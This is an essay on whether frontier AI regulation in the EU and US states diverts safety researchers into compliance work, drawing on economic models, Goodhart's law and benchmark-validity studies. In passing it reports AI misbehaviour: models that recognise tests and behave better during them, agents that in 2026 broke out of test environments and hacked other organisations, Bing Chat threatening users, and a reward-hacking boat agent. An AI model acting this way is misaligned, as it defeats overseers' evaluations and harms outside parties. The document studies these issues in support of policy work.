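# AI regulation and the displacement of safety research by compliance work

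## The worry, and the rules AI developers now work under

Governments in Europe and the United States now require the companies that build the most capable AI models to assess those models for catastrophic risks, publish safety policies and report serious incidents. Many people who want AI to be safe welcome these laws but worry that compliance work could displace research. Few people can do serious technical safety work, and a company may move them from problems that nobody yet knows how to solve to work that an auditor can check, such as documents, standard tests and checklists. Others expect the laws to force companies to do safety work they would have skipped, and to create funding for a science of measurement that would not otherwise exist.

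*Compliance work* is effort spent meeting a rule and proving that one has met it. *Open-ended safety research* is work on safety problems with no agreed solution or test of success, such as making sure a highly capable model has the aims its developers intended. *Displacement* is the general term for compliance work taking the place of open-ended research. *Crowding out* happens when required compliance work causes such research to fall, and *crowding in* happens when it causes the research to rise by bringing new money, staff, tools or attention.

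In an imaginary case, a developer plans to release a model in four weeks. Six people on its safety team have spent the autumn studying why the model seems to recognise tests and behaves better during them. They have no method for finding out how it would behave outside tests, and they don't know when they will have one. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, expects a report by release day. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out what the report must contain. For each relevant test, the team must explain how it ran and scored the test and how it drew out the model's full ability, and must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. The team writes the report instead of continuing its research, because only the report has a deadline and the threat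 of a fine.

### Four forms of displacement

That team spent hours on the report instead of the puzzle. Displacement can also happen while everyone keeps the same assignment. Suppose the report includes a score on a set of questions about making pathogens, and the team trains the model until it refuses all of them. The score is now perfect, but a user who words the request differently may still get an answer. The team worked on the test instead of the hazard, an example of Goodhart's law (when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure).

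Rules can keep old testing methods in use, a problem known as ossification. If a regulation or technical standard names a particular set of test questions, developers will keep running it after it stops being a useful test of newer models, and a researcher with a better test must either run both or persuade a committee to change the requirement.

Biased judgement is harder to see from outside. A researcher who concludes that a model has crossed a danger threshold may stop a launch or give evidence to a future plaintiff. Without lying, she can avoid that conclusion by calling the finding inconclusive or by not running the experiment that would settle it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote similar legal advice, which warns that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later implicate the company in a lawsuit. Their point, though,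 is that companies avoid recording such dangers when no law requires them to. The pressure is older than AI regulation, and a reporting duty can weaken or strengthen it, because the duty forces companies to record a finding but also makes the finding more damaging to them.

### What the developer would have done anyway

None of these examples proves displacement, because we don't know what the developer would have done without the rule. The six researchers might have gone back to their puzzle. They might equally have helped the product team ship faster, in which case the rule led to more safety work. The company might also have written nearly the same report anyway, for its customers or its reputation.

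Anthropic supported California's law before it passed, saying it would formalise processes that Anthropic and other AI companies already followed, as Albergotti (2025) reported in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*. The California Legislature likewise noted in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. A rule that formalises existing practice takes little time from research, but it also deserves little credit for that practice. It can still prevent developers from abandoning the practice, so its effect should be judged against what the same developers would do a few years later, under competitive pressure and with no law.

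The other forms each need their own comparison. Companies tune models to favourite benchmarks even without regulation, so anyone who blames a rule for test-chasing needs evidence that the rule made it worse. A rule that freezes a method does harm only if developers would otherwise have replaced that method. If a company hires new people for compliance work, research hours may not fall unless the salaries come out of the research budget.

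### Three types of rule

How much compliance work displaces safety research depends partly on how the rule is designed. A *prescriptive* rule requires specific steps or equipment, such as running a particular question set or filing a particular form within fifteen days. A *performance-based* rule requires a measurable result, such as a ceiling on the share of attacks that get past a model's safeguards, and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. A *management-based* rule requires a firm to write, follow and review its own plan for managing risk.

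Prescriptive rules are easy to check but go out of date. Performance-based rules let engineers choose how to meet a target, but they require a good measure of performance, and nobody has one for the hardest problems in AI safety. This is a large part of why recent AI laws rely on management-based rules, which leave the firm to judge itself and tempt the regulator to check only that the firm has a plan.

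### The European Union

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order measures to reduce risk, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also have a model withdrawn from the market. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

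The details are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can use to show they comply with the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, objected to "legal uncertainties" and to measures he said went well beyond the Act.

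Under the safety chapter, a signatory writes a safety framework, which sets out how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does when it finds them. For the main risks, the framework must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, it may not proceed until it has reduced the risk. This resembles a performance-based rule, except that the developer chooses the result it must reach and argues that the result is safe enough.

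The chapter's testing duty is the closest it comes to requiring open-ended research. Signatories must run evaluations that are at least state-of-the-art and must include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviours. An appendix, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), also requires them to minimise deception by the model during tests. A developer who took this requirement literally would have to work on something very like the six researchers' puzzle. But the duty to match the state of the art requires only the best available method, however weak, and improving on it is optional. One of the chapter's recitals expresses the hope that providers will advance the state of the art in safety, but a recital guides interpretation and is not itself a commitment.

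The European Commission has so far enforced the rules mostly by talking with developers. It describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool, with formal powers in reserve. The first hard case came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests and said that officials were still assessing the replies.

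The Act exempts research activities, but lawyers dispute how far the exemption extends, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The dispute matters for displacement because, if the Act covers experiments inside a test environment, developers may have to assess and document them for the regulator. That would discourage careless testing, but it would also make compliance work part of the research itself.

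### The American states and Washington

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they "approach" ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessment, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The statute sets no minimum standard for most of these approaches, but developers must follow the framework they publish or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

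Its definition of a reportable incident is narrow. A break-in by an AI agent that injured nobody and did less than a billion dollars of damage would generally count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls. But the EU's Code calls for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies California's framework and transparency duties, cuts the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, and lets a new state office add reporting requirements, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Companies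 reasonably want to know what will satisfy a law, but each answer moves a management-based rule a little closer to a prescriptive one.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the auditor must have technical expertise in AI model safety, and must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The audit covers compliance with the act and the internal controls behind it, but not whether the model is safe, so an auditor could pass a developer that faithfully follows a framework that requires little.

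At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, calls the result licensing in practice. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot classify its tests by type of rule.

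| Duty | Where it applies | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Write, follow and review a safety framework | EU Code, California, New York, Illinois (from 2028) | Management-based |
| Run state-of-the-art and open-ended tests | EU Code | Management-based, to a standard that moves with the field |
| Proceed only if risk is acceptable | EU Code | Performance-based in form, with a target the developer sets |
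| Protect models with listed security measures or equivalents | EU Code | Prescriptive, with a performance-based alternative |
| Give risk staff adequate money, people and computing power | EU Code | Management-based |
| Report on each new model | EU Code and all three states | Prescriptive |
| Report incidents by a deadline | EU Code and all three states | Prescriptive |
| Hire an independent auditor each year | Illinois (from 2028) | Prescriptive, applied largely to a management-based plan |

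Most of the duties with the firmest deadlines require developers to produce a document, while those that involve unsolved problems let developers decide how much work is enough. A manager with too few researchers therefore has a reason to staff the documentation first.

### The case against and the case for

Critics start with what the law fines developers for. An analyst for the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, quoted by Albergotti, says SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". OpenAI warned California's lawmakers against creating the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to the state's 1970 environmental review law, which began as a simple check on new building and, by Albergotti's account, became a source of long legal battles. Together these objections make a serious argument. Under SB 53, a company that makes a real advance in controlling its models but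 files late may owe a million dollars, while one that files complete and honest documents about a dangerous model and keeps to its own framework owes nothing. Managers will take this into account, and the amount of paperwork tends to grow.

The statute also penalises developers for making misleading statements about catastrophic risk and for failing to follow their own frameworks, so the slogan about paperwork is not quite fair to it. If a developer promised to hold back any model above some threshold and released one anyway, the Attorney General could sue over the release. The weakness is that the developer writes the promise and can make it vague enough to be hard to break.

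The defenders first argue that policymakers should not wait for better evidence before requiring disclosure, because disclosure would have to supply that evidence. Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they go about it. They argue that ignorance about AI's risks can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation but is a reason to adopt process regulation now, because policymakers otherwise see only what companies choose to release. For example, Microsoft never published a report on the 2023 incident in which its Bing Chat assistant threatened users.

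Nine of the fifteen measures they propose are duties to document something. Two more, public access and a power for courts to compare one developer's records with its peers', are meant to keep the documents from becoming perfunctory. A company that expects such a comparison has a reason to do the work the records describe. The argument therefore depends on outside scrutiny, but none of the seven jurisdictions they surveyed in February 2025 gave courts that power. Their observation that researchers neglect harms that are hard to measure, and that benchmarks are often poor proxies for real-world effects, also partly supports the critics. A law that demands test results will produce more results about harms that are easy to measure, and may reward safetywashing (presenting general capability gains, or activity of little safety value, as progress in safety).

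Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench ineffective policies, while one that waits may leave society exposed. They argue that SB 53 eases the dilemma by letting companies design their own risk management while requiring them to disclose the evidence behind it, which public bodies can then check. They regard the law as a first step, and want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

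The evidence they have in mind is for policymakers. A report could be just what a legislator needs and still delay its writers' research by a month, so the critics and the defenders could both be right about the same document. Whether the reports are worth that delay depends on what officials do with them, and California's emergency office does not have to begin publishing its annual summaries of incidents until January 2027.

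## What economic theory predicts when only part of safety can be measured

A standard economic model, built to explain pay, also describes the choice that the six researchers faced between their report and their puzzle. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over teachers' pay. Reformers wanted to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents replied that teachers would drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. The model shows when the opponents would be right.

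### The multitask model

A principal, here a regulator, wants work done by an agent, here an AI developer. The developer divides effort between a measured task, t₁, and an unmeasured task, t₂, at a total cost of C(t₁, t₂) in time, money and attention. The regulator sees only a noisy reading of t₁ and pays a reward, α, for each unit of it. A fine for falling short has much the same effect, since the developer gains by avoiding it.

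The agent adds effort to each task until the cost of one more unit equals the pay for it, which is α on the measured task and zero on the unmeasured one. The agent may still do some of the unmeasured task, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like some kinds of work and will do a certain amount unrewarded, as a safety team might with a puzzle it finds interesting.

Now suppose the principal raises α. The agent does more of the measured task, and the effect on the other task depends on two quantities. C₁₂ is the amount by which an extra unit of measured work raises the cost of the next unit of unmeasured work. C₂₂ is the rate at which unmeasured work gets costlier as the agent does more of it. Then:

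change in t₂ for each extra unit of t₁ = −C₁₂ / C₂₂

If the same people do both jobs, time spent on compliance reports leaves less time for research, so C₁₂ is positive and research falls. When C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, for instance, each extra unit of auditable work reduces research by half a unit. If an outside contractor runs the required tests on a separate budget, C₁₂ is zero and research stays where it was. C₁₂ can also be negative. For example, the software that runs the required tests might also run the researchers' own experiments, which makes research easier, so the team does more of it.

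The best reward for the measured task follows from this:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of one more unit of each task, C₁₁ is how quickly measured work gets harder as the agent does more of it, r is the agent's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. The numerator, which matters most here, is the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it drives out. If the lost research is valuable enough, the result is negative, and the principal should discourage the measured task. If the tasks help each other, the second value is added instead, and the reward should be larger.

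A critic of AI regulation could cite one of their theorems. A homeowner hires a builder. Anyone can check whether the builder finishes on time, but nobody can measure attention to detail, and the job is worthless without it. The builder can switch effort freely between the two. Any bonus for punctuality would then lead the builder to put all the effort into finishing on time, so the homeowner does best to pay a flat fee. By the same reasoning, if safety tests were worthless unless the unsolved safety problems were also solved, a regulator should not reward the tests at all.

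But the builder in the theorem does careful work for a flat fee, whereas an AI developer racing its rivals might do little open-ended research even without a rule. Measured work, such as protecting a model from theft, is also useful even if nobody ever solves the harder problems.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive two remedies. A principal who cannot reward a task can still encourage it by weakening the incentives for competing tasks, which for a regulator might mean requiring fewer forms or allowing longer deadlines. The principal can also assign easily measured tasks and other tasks to separate jobs, so that strong incentives for the first job don't pull people away from the second. A company can do this by giving a compliance department its own staff and budget. Some duties are hard to separate, such as the state-of-the-art testing required by the EU's Code, because the people with the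 knowledge to do it are often the researchers.

The evidence cited for the model comes from studies of electronics firms, which tended to use their own employees instead of independent sales agents where individual sales were hard to measure. This fits the model, but it concerns how firms organise and pay people, so it is weaker evidence about how a company responds to a regulator.

### A staffing example

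A hypothetical developer has 100 safety staff, with 20 on auditable work and 80 on open-ended research. A new rule requires 50 people on auditable work. If the company hires nobody and learns nothing useful from the extra work, its research staff falls from 80 to 50, a drop of more than a third.

New hires and better tools could make up the loss. If the company hires h new people and the compliance work yields tools that raise each researcher's productivity by a fraction g, the company does as much research as (50 + h)(1 + g) people would at the old productivity.

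| New hires (h) | People left for research | Productivity gain needed to match the old 80 (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60% |
| 10 | 60 | about 33% |
| 20 | 70 | about 14% |
| 30 | 80 | none |

The arithmetic assumes that people are interchangeable, so each new hire frees one full researcher. It also assumes that research output rises in proportion to headcount, that the tools help every researcher equally, and that the rule still requires 50 people however much the tools improve. It counts the auditable work as having no safety value, which understates the rule's benefit.

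It also assumes that all 80 researchers would have kept their posts without the rule. If competition would have cut them to 60 anyway, the company needs only ten hires with no productivity gain, or a 20 percent gain with no hires, to break even. But g can also be negative. If documenting every experiment for the regulator makes researchers a tenth less productive, the company needs 39 hires to get back to the output of 80.

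### Four ways a measure can fail

The staffing example leaves out the quality of the auditable work. Fifty people might spend the year improving a metric that no longer tracks safety, another instance of Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that often occur together. It uses "regulator" for anyone who acts on a measure, M, because they cannot observe the true goal, G.

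*Regressional* Goodhart can occur without any bad behaviour. The measure equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a model and submits the one with the best safety score to a licensing authority. If true safety and error vary equally and follow bell curves, a version that scores ten points above average is, on average, only five points safer. Only an exact measure avoids this, but a regulator who knows the size of the error can allow for it.

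In *extremal* Goodhart, a measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Among weak models, one that behaves well in tests probably behaves well in use. A regulator who demands a near-perfect score may approve models that can tell when they are being tested (evaluation awareness), and those models' scores are much weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

In *causal* Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the measure and safety. Careful companies tend to keep thorough safety records, because care produces both good records and safe products. If a regulator notices this and orders every company to keep thorough records, careless companies will have them too, and the regulator can no longer use the records to tell which companies are careful.

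In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with different aims works around the measure. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a law article, recounts how Nvidia responded after the United States required licences in October 2022 to export advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to fall within the limits and sold the new versions there. The Commerce Department banned those versions a year later. Its secretary, Gina Raimondo, promised that if companies again redesigned a chip to get around the limits, she would "control it the very next day."

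The causal and adversarial kinds matter most for displacement, because in both, people put effort into the measure itself. Lucky errors can mislead a regulator without taking up researchers' time.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure too far is merely useless, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure is wildly wrong (the tail of its error), and that long tails make harm more likely. A regulator will seldom know the tail for a test of catastrophic risk, because it consists of cases that nobody has yet seen.

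### Rules that miss their purpose

A rule can also fail when nobody games it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* takes its central idea from AI research, where designers often train a system on an easily measured stand-in for what they want. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI rewarded an AI agent for points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to finish the race. Instead, the agent drove in circles, collecting the same bonuses repeatedly and crashing into other boats. The article argues that laws rely on stand-ins in the same way. A rule is overinclusive when it restricts conduct it was not meant to restrict, and underinclusive when it allows conduct it was meant to prevent.

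American export controls on supercomputers were both too broad and too narrow. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as any machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary machines got faster, officials repeatedly raised the limit, which reached 85 billion by the end of 2000. By then buyers could link cheap unrestricted computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the speed of a single machine was a poor measure of what a country could build. The government still kept controls of this type until 2006.

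The computing thresholds in the EU's and California's laws are similar stand-ins. Training methods improve and computing gets cheaper. The article cites a rudimentary image classifier whose training cost fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. A fixed threshold will therefore miss newer models that reach dangerous abilities with less computation. It will also come to cover models that are no longer unusual, so safety staff will spend hours on compliance for models that hardly need it.

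Stand-ins can still be useful to lawmakers. A speed limit of 55 is easier to obey and enforce than an order to drive safely, even though some people drive safely at 60. The article recommends using fewer stand-ins where possible, writing the purpose into the law, updating rules quickly and reviewing them regularly. It concedes that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work, and that American agencies often treat periodic reviews as box-checking, so reviews meant to reduce bad compliance work can add to it. The article's cases illustrate well how rules fail, but they don't show how often, because they were chosen as examples.

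In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examine four American proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. A proposal is "vertically" misaligned when it doesn't match the harm it is meant to prevent, and "horizontally" misaligned when its goals conflict, as when stronger privacy makes discrimination harder to detect. It can also be infeasible, because the technology needed to comply doesn't exist or because no public body has the capacity to run the scheme. They warn that the result may be "regulation as window dressing", or worse.

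Their leading example, whether chatbots add much to the risk of biological weapons, concerned the models of 2023 and is now out of date. Their point about feasibility has held up better. They argue that a rule requiring every AI system to explain its decisions would run into several problems: explanation methods struggle with the most advanced systems, experts disagree about which method to use, and accuracy might suffer. A company facing such a rule can fund research into better explanations or simply label a document an explanation. The document is cheaper, and an auditor without an agreed standard has little basis for rejecting it.

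### When a safety rule changes what companies spend

The multitask model takes the cost of each task as given and leaves out competitors and customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) adds both. In its model, one company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. Unsafe answers cost those firms money. The provider can pay for safety training that helps all of them, and each firm can add its own. The provider invests first, the two sides bargain over fees, and the firms then invest and compete for customers, in that order.

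Without regulation, competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little because it never receives the full value of its contribution through bargaining.

Minimum safety standards never lower total investment in this model, but they can fail to raise it. Suppose each firm wants a total of 100 units of safety training and the provider supplies 40, so the firm adds 60. If a rule forces the provider up to 70, the firm cuts its own contribution to 30 and the total is still 100. An official who looked only at the provider would report a large improvement. The total rises only when the rule pushes the provider past 100. Standards that strict also cut profits, which may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies can raise investment without that loss, but at public expense.

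*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a slightly earlier and more pessimistic model, in which a weak rule can reduce safety if it covers only the firms that adapt an AI model and not the company that makes it. In the paper's worked example, safety is 0.50 without regulation, and a legal floor of 0.49 lowers it to 0.49. The maker knows that the adapting firm must reach the floor regardless, so if the two split revenue equally, the maker cuts its own contribution from 0.25 to zero and leaves the firm to do everything. Setting floors of 0.5 for the maker and 1 for the finished product instead doubles safety, and both companies earn more because each can rely on the other to do its part.

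Tsoy finds no such backfiring, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and its lack of direct competition among the adapting firms. The direction of the effect therefore depends on modelling choices that neither paper tests against data. The backfiring case does not closely describe the main AI laws in Europe and the American states, because these laws put their heaviest duties on the companies that make the largest models.

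A more serious limitation for the question of displacement is that both models treat safety as something companies can buy in larger or smaller amounts and a regulator can check. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, similar firms and a technology that doesn't disrupt the market, and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk. Safety in that model means having fewer accidents by using more training data. A rule could raise this kind of spending while open-ended research fell, and neither model would show the loss.

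### Which requirements a regulator can enforce

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) is entirely about enforcement. In its setup, the regulator can test a model's outputs but cannot look inside it. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence from a menu. Each licence pays out according to the test results, up to a cap. The regulator wants a menu under which every provider that fails the requirement expects to lose money and stays out, while every provider that meets it expects a profit.

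They prove that such a menu exists only if the set of failing results is closed (a technical condition about boundaries) and convex, meaning that any random mixture of failing models also fails. An average meets the second condition because if two models each block fewer than 90 percent of attacks, switching between them at random also blocks fewer than 90 percent.

Suppose a rule requires a model to block more than 75 percent of attacks in each of two categories, biological and cyber. Model A blocks 95 percent of the biological attacks and 60 percent of the cyber attacks. Model B does the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends each request to one of them by coin toss blocks 77.5 percent in both categories and passes without having improved either model. The mixture's expected payout from any licence is the average of the payouts for A and B. The regulator therefore cannot design a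 licence that gives an expected profit to the mixture, which satisfies the rule, and an expected loss to both A and B, which fail it.

Requirements about the worst-performing category typically have this defect, and so do checklists that require passing every item. A regulator can ban all such mixtures, which also shuts out some providers that do comply, or switch to a weighted average. In one experiment with image classifiers, a licence built on the right kind of set, with a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, worked as intended. A model trained to do well on hard cases reached the cap, while one that relied on misleading backgrounds never earned back its fee.

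The theorem assumes that providers respond to expected profit and know how their models perform, and regulators don't sell licences this way under current AI laws. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to a model, which would quickly expose a coin toss. Still, the result suggests that regulators face pressure to rely on averages, which are the easiest measures to enforce from outside. An average can look good even when one category of attack often succeeds, and a developer aiming for a good average has little reason to study that category.

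### How fixed the budget is, and whether the work overlaps

None of these models supplies values for h and g. The number of new hires depends partly on which budget pays for them. If a company gives its safety division a fixed number of posts, almost every post added for compliance is taken from research. If it treats compliance as a cost of selling the product, like tax accounting, research may lose nobody. Money may not be enough, however, when few people can do the work. A developer that hires 30 evaluators from universities and rival companies fills its own posts but leaves those employers short of staff. Over several years, steady demand might lead more people to train for the work. Statistical studies of other regulated industries and accounts from AI company insiders offer some evidence on budgets.

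Whether the two kinds of work compete or help each other probably depends on the duty. Attaching five random samples to a report teaches a researcher very little, but designing a test that draws out abilities a model doesn't normally show may be open-ended research. The effect can also change over time. Suppose the rule in the staffing example takes 30 researchers off research in its first year, and from the second year the company has 20 new hires and tools that raise productivity by 30 percent. The company then does the work of 91 researchers at the old productivity, 11 more than before the rule, and makes up the first year's loss in just under three more years.

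Someone with access to a company's staff lists could find h. Finding g is harder, because it requires measuring progress on problems that have no agreed test of success.

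## Tests of whether safety benchmarks measure safety

The economic models assume that a regulator can measure at least part of safety. AI developers do much of this measuring with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Several groups of researchers have tested whether safety benchmarks measure safety.

### Safetywashing and the capabilities score

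The word *safetywashing* comes from *greenwashing*, which means making a company look less harmful to the environment than it is. Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, proposed the word for making a project look more useful to AI safety than it is, though a reader replied that the term was already familiar in AI ethics in 2018. Scholl compared the practice to hotel signs that discourage guests from having their towels washed. The signs probably do a little good, but Scholl suspected that hotels would care less about waste if utilities were cheaper.

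Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected that many safety scores rise whenever a developer trains a bigger model, which would let a company present an ordinary capability gain as a safety advance. In *Safetywashing*, they found a way to measure this.

They began by collecting the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as school mathematics problems and medical exam questions. After putting the scores on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination gives each model a single number, the capabilities score, and accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the test results. A very small Qwen model scored −7.56 and a much larger Mixtral model scored 4.85.

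Next they ranked the same models on each safety benchmark and compared the two rankings. The correlation is 100 percent when the orders match exactly, about zero when unrelated, and −100 percent when one reverses the other. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5 percent between SAT and ACT mathematics scores, two American college entrance exams meant to measure much the same thing. They treated anything below 40 percent as low. In the results below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

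| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages (used in research on supervising very capable AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives conversational answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
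| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get past its safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. Ren and colleagues cautiously suggest that benchmarks tend to track capability when they test what a model knows, but not when they test how it behaves. For example, a capable model can score well on ETHICS by recognising wrong acts, even if it would commit them.

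Their calibration results show how a metric can mislead even when it is reported truthfully. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is 95 percent confident in every answer and right 95 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds a penalty for uncertainty to the calibration error, so the first model gets 0.0475 and the second gets 0.24. A company that replaced the second model with the first could report a fivefold improvement on a calibration metric even though calibration had not improved. Among the language models they studied, Brier scores had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure of calibration error alone.

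Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that safety researchers work on problems that scaling alone won't solve. They also conclude that alignment theory, which reasons from abstract arguments about how advanced AI might go wrong, is a counterproductive guide to research. That doesn't follow from the correlations. MT-Bench measures whether people like a chatbot's answers, which is very different from whether a model has the aims its developers intended. Its correlation with capability is therefore more a reason to doubt MT-Bench as a test of alignment than to doubt that alignment is a problem.

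The results also depend on which models are compared. A large model will outscore a tiny one on almost any test that requires competence, but the same test might still detect real differences in safety among a few leading models of similar capability. And if the companies with the most computing power also do the most safety training, safety and capability scores will rise together even when the benchmark measures safety well.

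### What later studies changed

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, to see whether tests of the same subject rank models in the same order. Reasoning tests mostly did, but tests of refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often didn't, and some correlations were negative. Desai and colleagues warn that this may only mean that safety comprises many different properties. Either way, a regulator that requires "a bias test" without naming one lets the developer pick the test on which its model scores best.

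They also partly confirm the link with capability. One question in BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning tests more closely than it tracked other bias tests, yet BBQ is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases. (Ren and colleagues had found a strong link with capability only in BBQ's unambiguous questions, so the two studies don't fully agree.) In a comparison covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format also predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did.

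Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, a finding that held up well. A developer that had to report only its refusal rate on harmful requests could therefore improve it by making the model less useful, and nobody would know without also testing the model on harmless requests.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690 on the headline metric and beats five of the 21 real models with valid results, because 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe and the metric gives no direct credit for recognising a safe one.

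Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. The top scorer among 18 models was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that correctly recognised only 4 percent of R-Judge's safe records. AgentHarm scores agreed fairly well with a separate test of jailbreaks, but both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so their agreement is weak evidence about safety in general.

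Wang and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge did better at ordinary tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but did not consistently behave more safely. More knowledgeable models did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44), though this correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers added more models. Two of the safety tests appeared to trade off against each other among seven models (−0.64), but not among 18. Small samples of models can produce strong correlations by chance, which is a reason to treat all the figures in this field with caution.

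*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to act harmfully as agents, likewise reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. It measured quality by a public ranking based on users' votes. Ren and colleagues had examined that ranking as an alignment benchmark and found that it tracked capability.

The worry that safety benchmarks measure capability rather than safety applies best to tests that resemble exams. Tests of behaviour often measure something other than capability, but their results disagree so much that a regulator can infer little from a model passing one about how it would do on the others.

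### What 445 benchmarks have in common

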